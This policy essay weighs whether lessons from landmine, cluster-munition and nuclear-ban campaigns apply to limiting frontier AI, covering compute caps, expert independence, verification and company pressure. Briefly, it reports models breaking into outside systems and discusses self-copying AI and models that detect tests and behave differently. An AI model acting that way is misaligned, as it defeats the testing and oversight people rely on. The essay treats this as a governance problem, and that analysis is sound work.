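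Compute is still worth limiting in another way. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. Their example company uses 64 percent, and they consider a cap of 15 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. If nothing else changed, cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent would roughly halve the speed of progress, since (15/64)^0.45 is about 0.52. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. This limit would also become less effective as AI did more of the labour.

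This condition therefore also holds only partly. Negotiators could write a usable definition, but they would have to keep revising it, whereas the mine ban's definition has not changed since 1997.

### What holders would give up

Armies that gave up mines lost a weapon without harming the civilian economy. By contrast, the frontier models that can look for flaws in an enemy's computers also write software, answer customers and speed up research. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. Even if the true figure is a tenth of that, no earlier campaign asked anyone to risk so much income.

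The military argument against restraint is that a rival would take the lead. An essay by Amodei, as summarised by Semafor, argued that democracies must outpace autocracies. In his later *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down while the United States keeps its lead, which he hopes to protect with controls on chip exports. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should agree to stay behind.

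The argument from rivalry is weak where it assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. If such a system would give its owner a decisive advantage, the side that is behind has reason to attack before it is finished, and haste makes the winner more likely to lose control of it. On this view, each of the two countries would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does.

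American scientists took years to persuade Soviet officials of a similar argument about missile defences. This condition fails for now because neither Washington nor Beijing treats frontier AI as dispensable.

### Experts who depend on developers

The people who know most about frontier models tend to work for the companies that build them. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and would make its rivals adopt testing it already does. Leaders of other large AI companies also backed his call for a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Their agreement can convince the public that the danger is real, or make people suspect that the industry wants to write its own rules.

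Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to do this. Karpf objects that evaluators who earn much less than the company employees they work beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He argues that bank supervisors can work inside banks only because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He compares evaluators without that backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

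But independence is also of little use without access. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026), an analysis for METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. The finding challenges the view that there is plenty of time, but METR could make it only because OpenAI had chosen to publish the data.

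This condition holds partly for frontier AI. The cluster munition campaign suggests that asking whether an expert's findings go against their employer's interests is a fairer test of credibility than asking who pays them. Ove Dullum's evidence against the M85 cluster submunition was more convincing because he worked for Norway's defence research establishment while Norway owned M85s. By this test, Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had broken into outside systems is more credible than its chief executive's plan for the industry. Academics such as Yoshua Bengio have less to gain from developers but also see less of their work.

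### Willing sponsors and absent holders

Finding a sponsor would be fairly easy. France and Canada have already signed a declaration on AI safety, and the UN Secretary-General wants a global framework within a year. A sponsor could go to the General Assembly or call its own conference to avoid the veto that stopped the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

The resulting treaty would restrain few of the companies building frontier AI. Unlike the mine ban, it would also do little for its own members. If Ghana and Norway promise not to train a superintelligence, which neither could do soon, their citizens remain just as exposed to one trained in California or Beijing. In this respect it would resemble the nuclear ban, most of whose members had already renounced nuclear weapons.

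Willing states have some leverage that the nuclear ban's supporters lacked. The European Union can restrict which models companies sell in its large market. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. If the Netherlands and Taiwan supplied only developers who accepted a limit, they could slow frontier AI without American or Chinese agreement. However, both rely on American protection, and the United States pressed its allies hard against a nuclear ban that threatened it much less than such a restriction would. The sponsor condition therefore holds only partly, because the governments most willing to lead have the least control over the developers.

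### Pressure in Washington and Beijing

American voters, researchers, courts and states are putting some pressure on the federal government or the companies. Most adults think AI is developing too fast, prominent employees have resigned, nonprofits have sued, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws. None of this yet threatens a president the way the Dutch prime minister was threatened by doubters in his own party over cruise missiles. People who think AI is moving too fast may also vote on other issues, such as prices or immigration.

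The White House has responded to the concern with a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence". Donald Trump signed it with six AI companies on 29 September, the same month he called AI safety fears a hoax, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies promised internal monitoring, outside reviews and board oversight, but Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The pressure changed what the president signed, but it did not slow any company down.

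In China, no independent coalition can organise voters against the government. The clearest signs of concern come from the state. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. An official warning states a position but is not domestic pressure, and Beijing is also trying to catch up with American developers. The warning may still matter, because experts who reach the leadership of a closed system can change policy quickly, as some Soviet scientists did. This condition holds partly in the United States, and there is little evidence that it holds in China.

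### Can outsiders check?

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why states can verify limits on some technologies that have both military and civilian uses but not on others. They ask how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, which depends on:

- whether the equipment looks different;
- whether developers build it in different ways;
- whether its owners deploy it differently;
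- how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other.

Vaynman and Volpe also ask how integrated the technology is, meaning how widely armies and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors must look closely if military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and if the technology is also highly integrated, close inspection gives away secrets unrelated to the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

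| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects, as with long-range ballistic missiles | Possible with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear material |
| Many uses | Possible with limited inspections or spying, as with warships | "Dead zone", as with cyber weapons and space systems |

States reached almost no agreements in the dead zone. In 1984, for example, the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons, because systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but they would have exposed other American secrets in space.

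Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. A data centre is large and uses a lot of electricity, so a satellite can find it. But its chips can switch from serving customers to training a military model within a day, and an inspector who looked closely enough to tell the difference might see the secrets of hundreds of businesses. Models are even harder to check. A company can copy one in hours, and an army may need only new instructions to turn a programming assistant into a hacking tool. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) adds that how hard it is to tell military from civilian uses changes as a developer builds and deploys a model, so an agreement might work at one stage and fail at another.

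A uranium plant leaves unique particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no obvious equivalent for AI. Kaplan's figures make hidden training seem more plausible. If a 2022-model Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 30,000 of them could complete 10^26 operations in a little over three months, using perhaps 40 megawatts, a small fraction of what the largest AI data centres use. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN therefore worries that agreements based on monitoring the largest clusters would miss dangerous training elsewhere. A commenter notes in reply that Anthropic's disclosure covers most of its models but not all, and that the strongest may well have used more computation.

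Companies could open their records instead. In the technical version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that basic audits of how companies use compute would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but they estimate that stricter audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. Those audits need the company's cooperation, so they do not meet the condition. At present the public often learns what a company has built only when the company chooses to disclose it. Kaplan's December charts included three internal models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic had not released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the world cannot see what is going on inside AI labs.

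Yet Vaynman and Volpe's theory concerns agreements that restrict military use and leave civilian use alone, so it fits some demands better than others. A halt to superintelligence would apply to everyone, so inspectors would not need to know whether a model was for an army or a bank. They would still see secrets and have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work, but that distinction would be easier to make.

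For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour whose effects others can observe. A ban on using AI to attack hospitals' computers would be an example. But states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done, which is little use against a danger that might be irreversible. Others can partly observe compliance for large data centres, but hardly at all for models.

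### Three demands compared

These verdicts apply to frontier AI as a whole, but campaigners can choose what to ask for.

| Condition | Human control over nuclear launch | Ban on self-copying AI | Halt to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Partly | No | No |
| Definable object | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Low or replaceable value | Yes | Partly | No |
| Knowledgeable messenger with no stake | Yes | Partly | Partly |
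| Sponsor state | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Forum without a veto | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure inside a holder | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Observable compliance | No | Partly | Partly |
| Closest past case | Blinding lasers | Cluster munitions | Nuclear ban treaty |

A rule requiring human control over nuclear launch is the easiest to obtain. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the ban on blinding lasers, the rule would forbid one use that most officers dislike and leave the rest of the technology alone. Nobody could inspect the software, but a state gains little from cheating, since an automatic launch system deters an enemy best if the enemy knows about it. The Soviet Union nevertheless built a partly automatic system in the 1980s and kept it secret. The rule would probably leave a gap, as the laser protocol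 does, because it might not cover a president who has six minutes to decide and only a machine's advice.

A ban on AI that can copy itself without permission would cause the kind of dispute that governments had over the M85. Developers would report that their models had passed, and critics would ask whether the test was realistic. A company may test a model with too little compute, much as Norway fired its shells onto hard gravel, or the model may detect the test and behave differently. Campaigners should therefore copy the cluster munition coalition and make developers prove that a model cannot copy itself, rather than leave critics to prove that it can. Companies would lose little by giving up self-copying, which no customer wants. But they would resist giving up the skills behind it, because a model that can manage a company's servers can already do most of what self-copying requires.

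The demand to halt superintelligence most resembles the nuclear ban treaty, because it asks the leading states to give up what they consider most valuable and could win the support of a large majority of countries without them. Its prospects are better in one respect. Nuclear-armed states already have weapons that they believe protect them, but nobody has a superintelligence, and no army has built its plans around one. If both governments came to believe that neither could control such a system, they would see no military value in it and might limit it for the reasons that led to the ABM Treaty. Scientists who can persuade officials in both capitals would then matter more than a majority vote at the UN.

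### Are companies the better target?

Several recent efforts bypass governments. Bengio has appealed to companies' employees, nonprofits have sued developers, and Pachocki and Kaplan are discussing common limits in public without waiting for a treaty. The number of companies that campaigners need to influence may also be shrinking. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, reports a forecast that the two companies are on course to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years.

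Companies are easier to influence than a defence ministry. They compete for a small number of researchers, who can leave, and for customers who care about a company's reputation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that when new employees choose Anthropic because of a safety practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, but employees could plausibly change companies' conduct this way without a law.

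The landmine campaign also put pressure on companies, and in 1997 Human Rights Watch persuaded 17 American firms, including Motorola, to stop supplying parts for mines. Those parts were a tiny share of Motorola's business, whereas frontier models are nearly all of Anthropic's and most of OpenAI's. Such a company can publish more data or admit evaluators without much loss, but its investors would fight a halt. It could also withdraw a voluntary promise as soon as a competitor moved ahead, without the six months' notice that Finland had to give before leaving the mine ban.

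Even companies that wanted to stop together would need help from governments. Competitors who agree to limit what they build may break antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would require government support. An agreement among American companies also would not bind Chinese ones. Campaigners therefore do better to press companies for disclosure, outside testing and perhaps a slower pace, which companies can adopt now and legislators can later make compulsory. To secure a halt, campaigners would still have to persuade the American and Chinese governments.
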